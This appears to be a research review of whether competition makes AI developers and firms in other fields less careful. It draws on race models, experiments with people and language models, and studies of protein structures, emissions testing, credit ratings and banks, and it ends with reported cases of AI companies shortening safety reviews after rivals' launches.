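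A developer can reveal its progress through a safety warning, even if it publishes no score. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds evidence of a dangerous capability and can warn those who would defend against it. The warning also suggests to a rival that the laboratory is advanced, since advanced systems are more likely to have dangerous capabilities. A rival that can still catch up may speed up, although the warning also confirms that haste is dangerous. If the lead is too large to overcome, the warning discourages the rival.

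Suppose half the laboratories that find such evidence are advanced, and a rival speeds up only if it sees at least a 40% chance that a warning came from an advanced one. If the law required every laboratory to publish, the rival would always speed up. When warnings are voluntary, advanced laboratories warn less often because they lose more if the rival speeds up. If the rival sped up after every warning, so few advanced laboratories would warn that speeding up would no longer be worthwhile. It therefore speeds up after only some warnings. Suppose an advanced laboratory loses twice as much as a less advanced one when the rival speeds up, and a warning is worth as much as the larger loss. The rival then speeds up after half of all warnings, and advanced laboratories warn two-thirds as often as the others. A reward that made warnings worth 50% more would produce 50% more of them, but the rival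 would speed up after 75% of them.

Even so, voluntary warnings do not necessarily do more harm than good. A laboratory whose only reason to warn is to make an accident less likely will do so only when it expects the defenders' response to reduce the risk by more than the rival's haste increases it. Ding finds that this condition may not hold when outside rewards give laboratories another reason to warn. Adding a confidential channel alongside public warnings can make rivals less likely to speed up after a public warning.

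Some evidence suggests that AI companies react to news of each other's progress. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software, and helped defenders fix them. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". OpenAI soon expanded its own cybersecurity access programme, but Ding notes that it is unclear from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. Anthropic's announcement also included benchmark results, so rivals did not have to infer progress from the warning. In a clearer case, OpenAI reported that it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. This shows that news can redirect research quickly, but not that it leads a company to drop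 precautions.

It may also matter whether a developer reveals how capable its systems are or how it is behaving. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, developers choose their precautions only once, so they cannot use information to check whether a rival is keeping its word. When developers can respond to each other, hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. This is a reason for openness that the one-shot models leave out.

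Even news about a rival's conduct can have mixed effects. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* models firms that each suspect their rival may never stop. If firms can quickly see when a rival stops, a firm that stops first can expect a willing rival to follow soon. But each firm also has more reason to let the other go first, since it loses less by waiting for confirmation. At intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can therefore rule out an equilibrium in which both stop at once, while much faster detection can bring it back.

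## What do people and AI models do in experimental races?

The models discussed so far assume that developers work out their best replies. Real people may respond to a rival differently or misread the game. To study how people behave, Fernández Domingos and Han had them race in pairs online. Their main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions.

Each participant ran an imaginary company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved the company one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half. Unsafe also paid 1.4 units more than Safe in that round, whatever the rival did. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

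Winners, including tied ones, could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything. Losers faced no such risk, and one player's setback did not harm the other. The experiment therefore tested private risk and cannot show how people behave when a catastrophe would hit everyone.

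### When it pays to play Safe

Suppose each player picks one action and keeps to it for nine rounds. If both play Safe, they tie, and each gets 50 plus 1 per round, or 59. If only one plays Unsafe, that player wins 100 plus 2.4 per round but loses it all with probability *p*, the maximum risk, so the expected payoff is 121.6(1 − *p*). The Safe player loses the race and gets 0.6 per round, or 5.4. If both play Unsafe, they tie, and each has an expected payoff of 68(1 − *p*).

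Safe is the best reply to Safe if 59 is at least 121.6(1 − *p*), which requires a maximum risk of 51.5% or more. Unsafe is the best reply to Unsafe if 68(1 − *p*) is at least 5.4, which holds up to a maximum risk of 92.1%. Between these thresholds, the race is a stag hunt. The last column of the table shows how confident a player must be that the rival will play Safe for Safe to be the better choice.

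| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe alone | Safe alone | Both Unsafe | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 | no amount is enough |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 | 68% |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 | 3% |

In the 10% group, Unsafe is the best reply to either choice, and two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones. The other two groups play a stag hunt, but choosing Safe takes considerable trust in the rival at 60% and hardly any at 90%.

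Real participants could switch between Safe and Unsafe from round to round, which makes some unsafe play sensible even in the 90% group. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move wins by half a step and, in a nine-round race, carries only a 10% chance of a setback. Still, each Unsafe move adds 1.5 times as much risk in the 90% group as in the 60% group, so we would expect fewer of them in the 90% group.

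### The stated risk made little difference

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses before collecting data. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected participants' general attitude to risk to predict how often those participants chose Unsafe. They measured this attitude by asking each participant to choose one of six gambles.

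The data supported neither. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group. A winner who chose Unsafe at the average rate had about a 33% chance of losing everything in the 60% group and a 51% chance in the 90% group. The choice of gamble did not predict unsafe play either.

Fernández Domingos and Han later added the 10% group, after seeing that people were not behaving as their original model predicted. This group chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the other groups is statistically significant in a direct comparison, but not in regressions that control for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. About 69% of the 10% group was South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group.

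Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that people responded more to the state of the race than to the level of risk, and that competition changes the strategic value of taking a risk. But people would also have behaved the same way at 60% and 90% risk if they had paid little attention to the risk, which would be closer to misjudgment than to rivalry. Participants probably knew the rules, since they all had to pass a comprehension test and saw their current risk on screen in every round. They may still have given the risk too little weight, especially with only a few pounds at stake.

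The experiment cannot show whether rivalry or misjudgment of risk better explains the Unsafe choices, because every participant had a rival. A control group of lone players, each sure of the 100-unit prize if they avoided a setback, could help separate the two. In a nine-round race, a lone player would gain 1.4 units from one Unsafe move but lose about 7 on average at a maximum risk of 60%, or about 11 at 90%. A lone player who weighed the risk correctly would therefore always choose Safe. Misjudgment would be the better explanation if lone players chose Unsafe as often as paired ones, and rivalry would be the better explanation if they hardly ever did.

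### Copying a rival and falling behind

After the two hypotheses failed, Fernández Domingos and Han searched the data for other patterns. Such a search can pick up coincidences, so its findings are weaker evidence than a confirmed prediction.

The strongest pattern in the main regressions is that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In the fullest regression, the coefficient is 0.607 (*p* = 0.002), so an Unsafe move by the rival multiplies the odds of an Unsafe reply by 1.8. This would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to 65%.

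Some of this may not be a response to the rival, because a player inclined to choose Unsafe may provoke the rival into doing the same and then carry on as before. Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered regression allows for some pairs being more prone to unsafe play throughout. In it, the coefficient for the rival's last move falls to 0.282 (*p* = 0.057), and the strongest predictor is the player's own last move.

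The two regressions also give different results on whether unsafe play leads to more unsafe play. In the main regression, the odds of choosing Unsafe are about 2.3 times as high after both players chose Unsafe as after both chose Safe. In the registered regression, there is almost no difference. However, its allowance for differences between pairs may remove some of the effect of retaliation, because two players who keep retaliating also choose Unsafe throughout. A cleaner test would look only at the second round, because the pairing was random and the rival's first move could not have been a reaction to the player.

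Even a player who really is copying a rival may be doing so to keep up, to punish the rival, or because the results screen showed that the rival earned more in the last round. Only the first of these reasons is the competitive pressure that the race models describe.

The paper's title refers to another pattern, in which falling behind makes people choose Unsafe. In the fullest regression, being one step behind raises the odds of an Unsafe choice by 34%, which would raise a 50% chance to 57%. The effect is barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it becomes non-significant (*p* = 0.113) when the regression leaves out the player's first-round choice. It also applies only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. Adding the regression's coefficients gives the estimate for each situation, where a negative number means that players who are ahead choose Unsafe less often.

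| Choices in the previous round | Effect of being one step ahead | Same, without first-round choice |
|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | −0.30 | −0.24 |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +0.17 | +0.21 |
| Both Unsafe | +0.21 | +0.25 |

After choosing Unsafe themselves, people were, if anything, more likely to choose it again when ahead. Simpler regressions that estimate one effect for all four situations also give small positive numbers, 0.11 and 0.07, neither significant at the 5% level.

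Falling behind may still affect players' choices. Unsafe moves advance a player faster, so habitual risk-takers tend to be in front, which could hide a fear of falling behind among everyone else. To separate habitual risk-taking from the effect of falling behind, an experimenter would have to give randomly chosen players a head start.

### A model with four strategies

To explain the copying, Fernández Domingos and Han built a model in which each player follows one of four strategies. Always Safe and Always Unsafe play the same move whatever the rival does. The other two copy the rival's last move, but Conditionally Safe starts with Safe and Conditionally Antisocial Safe starts with Unsafe.

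Once players can use conditional strategies, Always Safe is no longer an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a player who starts with Unsafe and then copies the rival plays Unsafe only once, stays half a step ahead and wins with little danger. At maximum risks of 10% and 60%, the equilibria consist of players who start with Unsafe and keep playing it against each other.

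At 90%, the only equilibrium is for both players to be Conditionally Safe, and two such players choose Safe throughout. Against an always-Unsafe rival, a Conditionally Safe player falls half a step behind in the first round and never catches up. This is an advantage because losers face no setback. Over nine rounds, the player keeps 16.6 units, while a second always-Unsafe player could expect 6.8. The safest course against an always-Unsafe rival is therefore to stay close behind. Coming second would not offer this protection if one developer's catastrophe would destroy everyone's prospects.

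The model's imaginary players compare earnings, tend to copy the strategy of whoever earns more, and occasionally switch at random. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the model and reports that its main settings predict unsafe play of 99% in the 10% group, 98% in the 60% group and 2% in the 90% group. Among real participants, unsafe play did not drop between the 60% and 90% groups.

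Fernández Domingos and Han get a much better fit by making imitation almost random. In the best-fitting version, a player who compares strategies with someone earning 50 units more adopts that player's strategy 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The resulting averages resemble the human ones, but many other models in which people choose partly at random would produce similar averages, so the fit is weak evidence that competition caused the behaviour.

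### The same race with language models

Pham and colleagues had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same game, each against a copy of itself. In the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and 73% to 83% for the three Gemini models. People chose it 56% of the time.

The models also responded differently to the stated risk. Here are the shares of Unsafe choices for people and for the five models whose results Pham and colleagues break down by risk level, with 20 players per model at each level. The human figures exclude the first round.

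| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. So at least four of the seven models became more cautious as the risk rose, and the three Gemini models did so even between 60% and 90%, where people did not. Having a rival does not by itself make a player ignore the stated risk, which gives some support to the view that people paid too little attention to that risk.

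Pham and colleagues also measured how much each piece of information helped predict a player's next move. For people, the rival's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight, and the gap between the players for only 14%. Even with all the information, the predictions were only 54% accurate when Safe and Unsafe choices counted equally, compared with 50% for guessing. Among the models, Claude Sonnet 5 came closest to the human pattern, with 51% of the weight on the rival's last move. For GPT-5-nano, the gap between the players mattered most, and the rival's last move hardly mattered.

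Instructions affected the models' play much more than anything that happened in the race. Pham and colleagues gave some models a sentence describing the company's executive, on a six-step scale from very cautious to very fond of risk. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most risk-loving raised unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among human participants, attitude to risk was almost uncorrelated with unsafe play.

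These results are hard to interpret because the models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. Some of the seven may do much better, but nobody has given them the same test.

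Qwen's choices also changed with the presentation. When Pham and colleagues described the game as a technology race, Qwen never chose Unsafe, but it did so about a third of the time with some other stories. The rules were the same, so a model that understood the game would have had no reason to choose differently. When the researchers showed Qwen the correct payoff and risk for each option, its unsafe play rose from 52% to 61%, although the margins of error overlap.

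Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano chose it between 84% and 87% of the time. The payoffs in each round change with the number of players, so these figures do not isolate the effect of adding a rival.

In the larger races, too, a player's position can be a misleading guide to why it takes risks. Without a description of its executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading, as a fear of falling behind would predict. With the most risk-loving descriptions, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). Pham and colleagues suspect that those players were leading because they had often chosen Unsafe, a problem that also affects the human data.

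### Experiments that vary the competition

Neither of these studies included players without a rival, but economists have run simpler experiments that did. In *Myopic risk-taking in tournaments*, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2012) gave 280 Norwegian students 100 units in each of nine rounds. The students could bet any number of these units on a lottery. They had a one-in-three chance of gaining two and a half times their stake, and otherwise lost it. Some students kept what they earned. Others competed in groups of three for a single prize of 600 kroner (about $108 at the time), which went to whoever had the most units at the end.

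| Average stake | Paid for own earnings | Competing for one prize |
|---|---|---|
| New stake and results every round | 49 | 60 |
| New stake and results every three rounds | 59 | 55 |

Competition increased risk-taking only when the students could follow their rivals round by round. The main statistical tests treat a student's nine decisions as if they came from nine different people, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The published version of the paper, Eriksen and Kvaløy's *Myopic risk-taking in tournaments* (2014), describes only "a tendency" for competitors to take more risk when they evaluate their investments more often.

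This experiment also gives better evidence about how falling behind affects risk-taking, because a student's position depended heavily on luck in the lottery, whereas in the AI race each Unsafe move reliably put a player further ahead. When students saw results every round, those who were trailing staked 68 units on average, and those who were leading staked 47. The difference remained when Eriksen and Kvaløy controlled for the student's previous stake. When students saw results every three rounds, those who were trailing took more risk only in the last third of the contest.

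That fits the theory that followers gamble because they have less to lose. *Risk-taking tournaments* (Nieken and Sliwka, 2010) likewise found that people in a two-person contest mostly acted in line with theory. The paper's model predicts that risk-taking depends on the size of the lead and on how correlated the outcomes of the players' risky options are.

People also seem to take more risk when competition is more intense. Spadoni and Potters (2018), in *The effect of competition on risk taking in contests*, compared two-player and eight-player contests. In some, a better performance only improved the odds of winning, and in others the best performance always won. Their results suggest that people are most inclined to take extra risk when there are many players and the best performance is sure to win. Schedlinsky, Sommer and Wöhrmann (2016), in *Risk-taking in tournaments*, found that people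 take more risk when a smaller proportion of contestants can win.

Gambling can be a sensible way to win most of these contests, but Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015), in *No guts, no glory*, designed one in which it never is. In each of 15 rounds, students started with 100 units and could bet any amount on a lottery. A bet had a 20% chance of paying out four times the stake, and otherwise the student lost the stake. Whoever ended the round with the most units won a cash prize, and the others got nothing.

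A student who bets nothing keeps 100 units and beats everyone who bets and loses. If three opponents all bet, the chance that they all lose is 0.8³, or 51%, while a student's own bet wins 20% of the time. Betting nothing is at least as good as any other choice, whatever the opponents do and whatever the student's attitude to risk.

| Contest | Average bet | Students' bets that were zero |
|---|---|---|
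| Two contestants | 18 | 63% |
| Four contestants | 37 | 28% |
| Four contestants, told the winner's total | 51 | 20% |

Students risked more when they had more opponents, even though the risk could not help them. This may be partly because betting nothing is more obviously right against a single opponent, who will lose a bet 80% of the time. That does not explain the effect of telling students the winner's total, because the contest was otherwise the same. Seeing a winning total of exactly 100 could help students, because it showed that the winner had bet nothing, and those who saw one were more likely to bet nothing in the next round. But a higher total meant that the winner had bet and been lucky, and the higher it was, the more the other students tended to bet in the next round.

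Students who understood the odds would have had no reason to bet, however many opponents they had. Rivalry increased the betting by making students more likely to misunderstand the odds, not by making the risk worth taking.

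## Has competition lowered safety in other fields?

The students in these experiments played unfamiliar games for small prizes. Economists have also studied whether more competition makes scientists, mechanics, credit analysts and bankers less careful in jobs they understand, where their incomes are at stake. Except in one survey experiment, the economists could not assign competition at random, so they needed a convincing comparison with people who faced less of it.

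### Racing to publish first

The closest parallel to an AI race comes from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins and whoever publishes a structure first gets more of the credit. They deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores how well each structure fits the experimental data. These scores measure the quality of a team's work, regardless of the protein's importance.

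Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, predicted how many citations each protein structure would attract, using facts available before the project began. They compared promising proteins, at the 90th percentile of predicted citations, with unpromising ones at the 10th. Teams raced each other on about 10% of the promising proteins, compared with 6% of the unpromising ones. Scientists finished the promising structures about two and a half months sooner, but the quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower. A drop of that size would move an average structure into roughly the bottom quarter.

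The quality gap might exist because promising proteins are harder to work on. Controlling for the proteins' size and complexity shrinks the gap by only a tenth, but these controls could miss other sources of difficulty. Hill and Stein therefore looked at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose mission is to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish papers on only about 20% of their structures, compared with more than 80% for other scientists, so they have less reason to worry about coming second.

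| Promising compared with unpromising proteins | Time from data to deposit | Quality (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Most scientists | 2.5 months shorter | 0.65 lower |
| Structural-genomics groups | 1.8 months longer | 0.26 lower |

If promising proteins are equally hard for everyone, the difference between the rows means that competition shortens the work by about four months and lowers its quality by 0.4 standard deviations. Hill and Stein consider this estimate conservative, because the structural-genomics groups may also care somewhat about being first. But these groups tend to work on smaller, simpler proteins, so other scientists without rivals might not behave exactly as they do.

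A more direct test gives a weaker result. Structures that were actually in a race took about five months less than others of similar complexity, but their quality was no different. Hill and Stein reply that scientists react to the threat of a rival, and that actual races are a noisy measure of that threat. However, that noise should hide a difference in speed as much as a difference in quality, and the difference in speed is clear. Stronger teams may be more likely to end up in races, which would mask a loss of quality, or the loss may be smaller than the main estimate.

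The survey experiment avoids these problems because Hill and Stein randomly chose what each scientist read. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. Those told that a rival team was very probably doing the same work expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told there was probably no rival. The first group also planned 3.4% fewer quality checks overall, and 5% to 10% fewer of the most substantial ones, such as repeating key experiments. A larger survey of 8,237 researchers found similar effects in most of the other fields it covered. The answers are statements of intent, and only about one in ten of the structural biologists contacted replied. Competition reduced the planned time far more than the planned checks, so some of the extra speed may have come from working harder.

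The reward for winning a race can be modest. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), Hill and Stein found that teams that lost the race to determine a protein structure were only 2.6% less likely to publish, although the winners got more attention.

Structural biologists once had a custom that prevented some of these races. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, usually the most uncertain step, other teams let it finish the structure without competing. The custom became too hard to enforce as the field grew and unsolved structures became scarcer, and scientists now keep their projects secret.

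Most of the damage from haste was reversible. Later teams produced better versions of many structures and closed about three-quarters of the quality gap, although the best version took four years on average to appear. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The estimate is rough, partly because they assume that scientists would not have needed to redo any of these structures if nobody had raced.

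### Customers who want leniency

In most industries, companies compete for customers rather than to finish first. Whether this makes them more careful depends on what customers want. In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet emissions standards. The state fixes the price of a test, so a garage cannot attract customers by charging less. But it can attract them by passing cars that should fail, and then earn money from their repairs for years. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

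Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages. On average, 93% of cars passed. Each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after controls for the neighbourhood and for the car's model, age and mileage. This is equivalent to passing about one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise have failed.

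Denser areas could differ in other ways, but comparing older and newer cars helps to rule this out, because one way of cheating works better on older cars. A mechanic can erase the fault codes from a car's computer, which then needs some driving before all its self-checks are ready again. The rules let cars from 1996 to 2000 take the test with two of these checks incomplete, but newer cars with only one. Each nearby competitor raised the pass rate by 0.25 points among older cars but made almost no difference among newer ones. A general difference between neighbourhoods would be unlikely to affect the two groups so differently.

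A second check is less convincing. Some garages test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and have no customers to lose. Bennett and colleagues' explanation predicts that these garages would not become more lenient when they had more neighbours, and they did not. But their pass rate fell by about 0.8 points for each neighbour, a much larger change than at garages open to the public. Competition cannot explain that fall, so the controls probably miss some differences between locations. Bennett and colleagues caution that their results do not definitively show cause and effect.

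New garages reacted to competition about four times as strongly as established ones, and Bennett and colleagues conclude that new garages lead the race to the bottom. But new garages with no competitors nearby were stricter than established ones. By the paper's estimates, they became more lenient than established garages only when they had at least five competitors within 0.2 miles.

Competition also seems to explain only a small part of the cheating. Bennett and colleagues estimate that competition led garages to wrongly pass at least 39,000 cars in four years, equal to about 2% of the number that failed. Earlier studies of an older kind of test in California, Mexico and New York estimated that garages fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed. The two figures are not directly comparable, and customers can drive further than 0.2 miles to find a lenient garage. But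 even a garage with no close competitor can gain from pleasing its customers.

This cheating is unlikely to be a misjudgment, because a mechanic who erases a fault code knows the fault is there. The harm falls mainly on people who breathe the exhaust, and neither the garage nor the car's owner has to pay for it.

### Who pays for a credit rating

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to default on its debts. Investors use the ratings, but the companies that issue the bonds usually pay for the ratings and want them to be high. For decades, two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), dominated the business. Then a competitor, Fitch, increased its share of corporate bond ratings in a typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

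*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares industries in which Fitch's market share grew at different rates. Where its share rose by 14 percentage points, about one firm in five got a rating one step higher from the established agencies, or one in nine with more detailed controls. Ratings also became less useful for predicting default. When Fitch's share was low, firms that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as sound, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high.

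Becker and Milbourn favor the explanation that a rating agency protects its reputation because it expects to profit from it later. Competition reduces those future profits, so a good reputation is worth less. Rating errors also take a long time to show, since many bonds have ten or twenty years to run when first rated.

Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute this result in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* They found no link between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings after accounting for unobserved differences between industries. Becker and Milbourn had already accounted for permanent differences, but a change within an industry could have both attracted Fitch and raised ratings. This criticism applies more directly to the claim that ratings became too generous than to the evidence that they became worse at predicting defaults.

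A different kind of competitor, the Egan-Jones Rating Company, may have improved S&P's credit ratings. Investors, rather than issuers, pay Egan-Jones. *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality…?* (Xia, 2014) compared S&P's ratings of each firm before and after Egan-Jones began to cover it. S&P's ratings became more responsive to credit risk, and changes in them carried more information. Xia attributes this to the new coverage making S&P worry more about its reputation. However, S&P's ratings might have become more responsive anyway if Egan-Jones tended to start covering firms when their finances were changing.

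Ratings are not always better when investors pay for them. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, found that S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than those of Egan-Jones, which investors pay, while Fitch's were less strict than Egan-Jones's and no more accurate. An independent competitor can still make an established agency's mistakes easier to spot, even if its own ratings are no better.

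Becker and Milbourn mention two more cases in which competition helped. When S&P began rating insurance companies, which only one agency had rated before, the ratings became more informative. Competition also improved the work of stock analysts. The investors who use their forecasts pay for them indirectly, and most forecasts are soon proved right or wrong.

With government debt, the effect of competition on ratings depended on which agency was growing. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* finds that, between 2000 and 2016, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller agency, did.

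### Banks with more to lose

Economists disagree about whether competition makes banks take more risk or less. One theory holds that competition increases risk-taking by reducing a bank's "charter value", the future profits it would lose if it failed. Suppose a risky loan would earn a bank 5 but has a 10% chance of bankrupting it. If the bank expects future profits worth 100, the expected loss is 10, so it refuses the loan. If new competitors reduce those profits to 30, the expected loss is only 3, so it makes the loan.

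Deposit insurance strengthens this effect. Insured depositors have little reason to avoid a risky bank, and if the insurer charges every bank the same, a bank that takes more risk does not pay more. Keeley (1990) argued in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* that this was why American banks ran into trouble in the early 1980s after decades of relative calm. The working paper of the same title used data on 85 large banks from 1970 to 1986. Keeley found that competition had reduced charter values and that banks had responded by taking more risk and holding less capital to absorb losses. But much else changed for banks in those years, so it is hard to tell how much of their extra risk came from competition.

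In *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, Boyd and de Nicoló (2005) reviewed the evidence on banks and called it "mixed". They also showed that competition can make banks safer by changing how their borrowers behave. Suppose a firm borrows 100 to fund one of two projects. One is certain to return 120. The other has a 50% chance of returning 135 and otherwise returns nothing, in which case the firm cannot repay the bank.

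| Interest rate | Firm's profit from the safe project | Firm's expected profit from the risky project |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 17 | 16 |
| 8% | 12 | 13.5 |

A bank with few competitors can charge more for loans, which pushes its borrowers towards riskier projects. For example, a firm might choose a safe project if it borrows at 3% interest but gamble at 8%, because the bank bears the loss if the gamble fails. When competition lowers interest rates, fewer loans go bad, but the bank also earns less from the borrowers who repay, so it has less income to cover its remaining losses. Competition can therefore make the bank either safer or riskier.

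### What separates these cases

The effect of competition on standards depends on whether the people choosing between competitors can see quality and whether they reward it. Car owners can see whether a garage is strict, and many prefer one that isn't. Anyone can look up the quality of a protein structure, yet scientists hurry because being first earns them more credit. Competition is more likely to raise standards when the people who would suffer from poor work can recognise it and take their business elsewhere.

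| Field | Whose choice matters most | What they reward | Who bears much of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | journals and other scientists | being first, as well as quality | scientists who need better structures |
| Emissions tests | car owners | passing the test | the public |
| Ratings paid for by issuers | companies that issue bonds | high ratings | investors |
| Ratings paid for by investors | investors | useful ratings | investors |
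| Banks with insured deposits | depositors | good interest rates and service | the deposit insurer |

When the harm falls on outsiders, less competition does not necessarily reduce it, because competitors can agree to lower standards as well as raise them. Three German carmakers, for example, agreed to limit the size of the tanks for a fluid that removes pollutants from diesel exhaust. Smaller tanks left more room in the trunk, which customers value, but made the cars pollute more.

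AI developers' customers can notice everyday faults and switch to a more reliable system. They are much less able to judge whether a system has a small chance of causing a catastrophe, and most of the harm would fall on other people. Like car owners looking for a lenient garage, some customers may even prefer weaker safeguards, for instance if stronger ones block requests they consider harmless.

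Being first could also be worth more in AI than in structural biology, where the losers can usually still publish. If a small advantage makes scientists plan to finish six months sooner, a lasting lead in AI could create much stronger pressure. The studies of garages, rating agencies and banks are less directly comparable, because those firms competed for business rather than to finish first. They are still relevant because AI developers also compete for customers, and this competition could reduce the future profits that give a developer a reason to avoid failure.

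None of these fields had a hazard that could destroy every competitor, which is their biggest difference from AI development. Banking comes closest, since one failure can spread to other banks, but some banks survive even a severe crisis. A garage that passes a dirty car may lose its licence, but the car does not threaten the survival of the garage or its neighbours. An AI developer might be more careful than a garage because a catastrophe would destroy its own prospects too. As the models showed, though, that risk may not deter a developer that expects a rival to cause the same catastrophe anyway.

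The harm in these fields was also easier to limit. Another team can solve a protein's structure again, and a car that wrongly passes its emissions test will be tested again the next year. Nobody could correct an AI catastrophe that destroyed everything the developers were competing for. The average effect of competition could then be a poor guide to its danger. Letting through one more failing car in 80 makes the air only slightly dirtier, but if one careless developer could cause a catastrophe for everyone, competition would be dangerous even if it made most developers no less careful.

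## Have AI developers cut safety work because of rivals?

Bennett and colleagues could compare garages that had many competitors with garages that had few, but nobody can do the same for the leading AI developers, because all of them have rivals. Researchers therefore can't directly observe how a developer would behave without competitors. The best substitutes are changes in a company's conduct just after a rival acted, internal documents that explain its decisions, and the accounts of people who worked there. None of these is neutral, because companies want to look careful and people who leave in protest want others to see that they had good cause.

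### Before and after ChatGPT

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Google already had a similar system, LaMDA, but had not opened it fully to the public. According to CNBC, Google executives told staff the next month that the company had to move more conservatively than a start-up, because wrong answers would do more damage to its reputation.

Google changed the policy within weeks. In January 2023 the New York Times described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept when releasing AI, and to create a "green lane" for faster ethical reviews. Google released its own chatbot, Bard, to the public in March. Bloomberg later reported that a manager had overruled reviewers who thought Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. The manager replied that senior leaders had seen the full list of risks and approved a limited, experimental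 launch.

Google's technology was much the same in March as in November, and the most obvious change was a rival's product. The evidence from Microsoft is plainer. In an email quoted by the New York Times in April 2023, the executive Sam Schillace used first-mover advantage as a reason to postpone precautions. He called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later, because the first company to start would be the long-term winner.

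But Google also learned from ChatGPT that a company could release a chatbot that made things up, attract millions of users and keep its reputation. If Google had overestimated how angry the public would be, this gave it a reason to be less cautious even if OpenAI had shut down the next day. The internal documents suggest that rivalry was the larger influence, though the two can't be separated by timing alone. Also, Google's reviewers were worried about everyday risks, such as false or harmful advice, rather than catastrophes.

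Anthropic held back a model in the same period. It says in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up progress across the industry. It released Claude in March 2023, once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. After ChatGPT, the race that Anthropic had hoped not to provoke was under way, so waiting could no longer prevent much. On this account, rivals' conduct determined how long Anthropic held back. But outsiders have only Anthropic's word for its reasons, and the young company may also have had no finished product to sell in 2022.

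### Shorter tests and missing documents

In May 2024 OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations, one day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported in July that staff had squeezed the main safety tests into one week to meet the launch date, and that OpenAI had invited them to the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. The Wall Street Journal later reported that staff had nine days for the tests and that executives wanted to launch ahead of Google. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff but said it had not cut corners.

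This is the most direct link between a rival and shortened safety testing, because OpenAI set its deadline around Google's schedule. OpenAI stood to gain some publicity at Google's expense, which is much less than the lasting lead at stake in the race models. It is harder to tell how much safety OpenAI gave up. The Journal's sources described 20-hour days, and nine of those add up to 180 hours, more than four ordinary working weeks. But they also said that the testers had no time to double-check their results. The sources were unhappy with the process and spoke anonymously.

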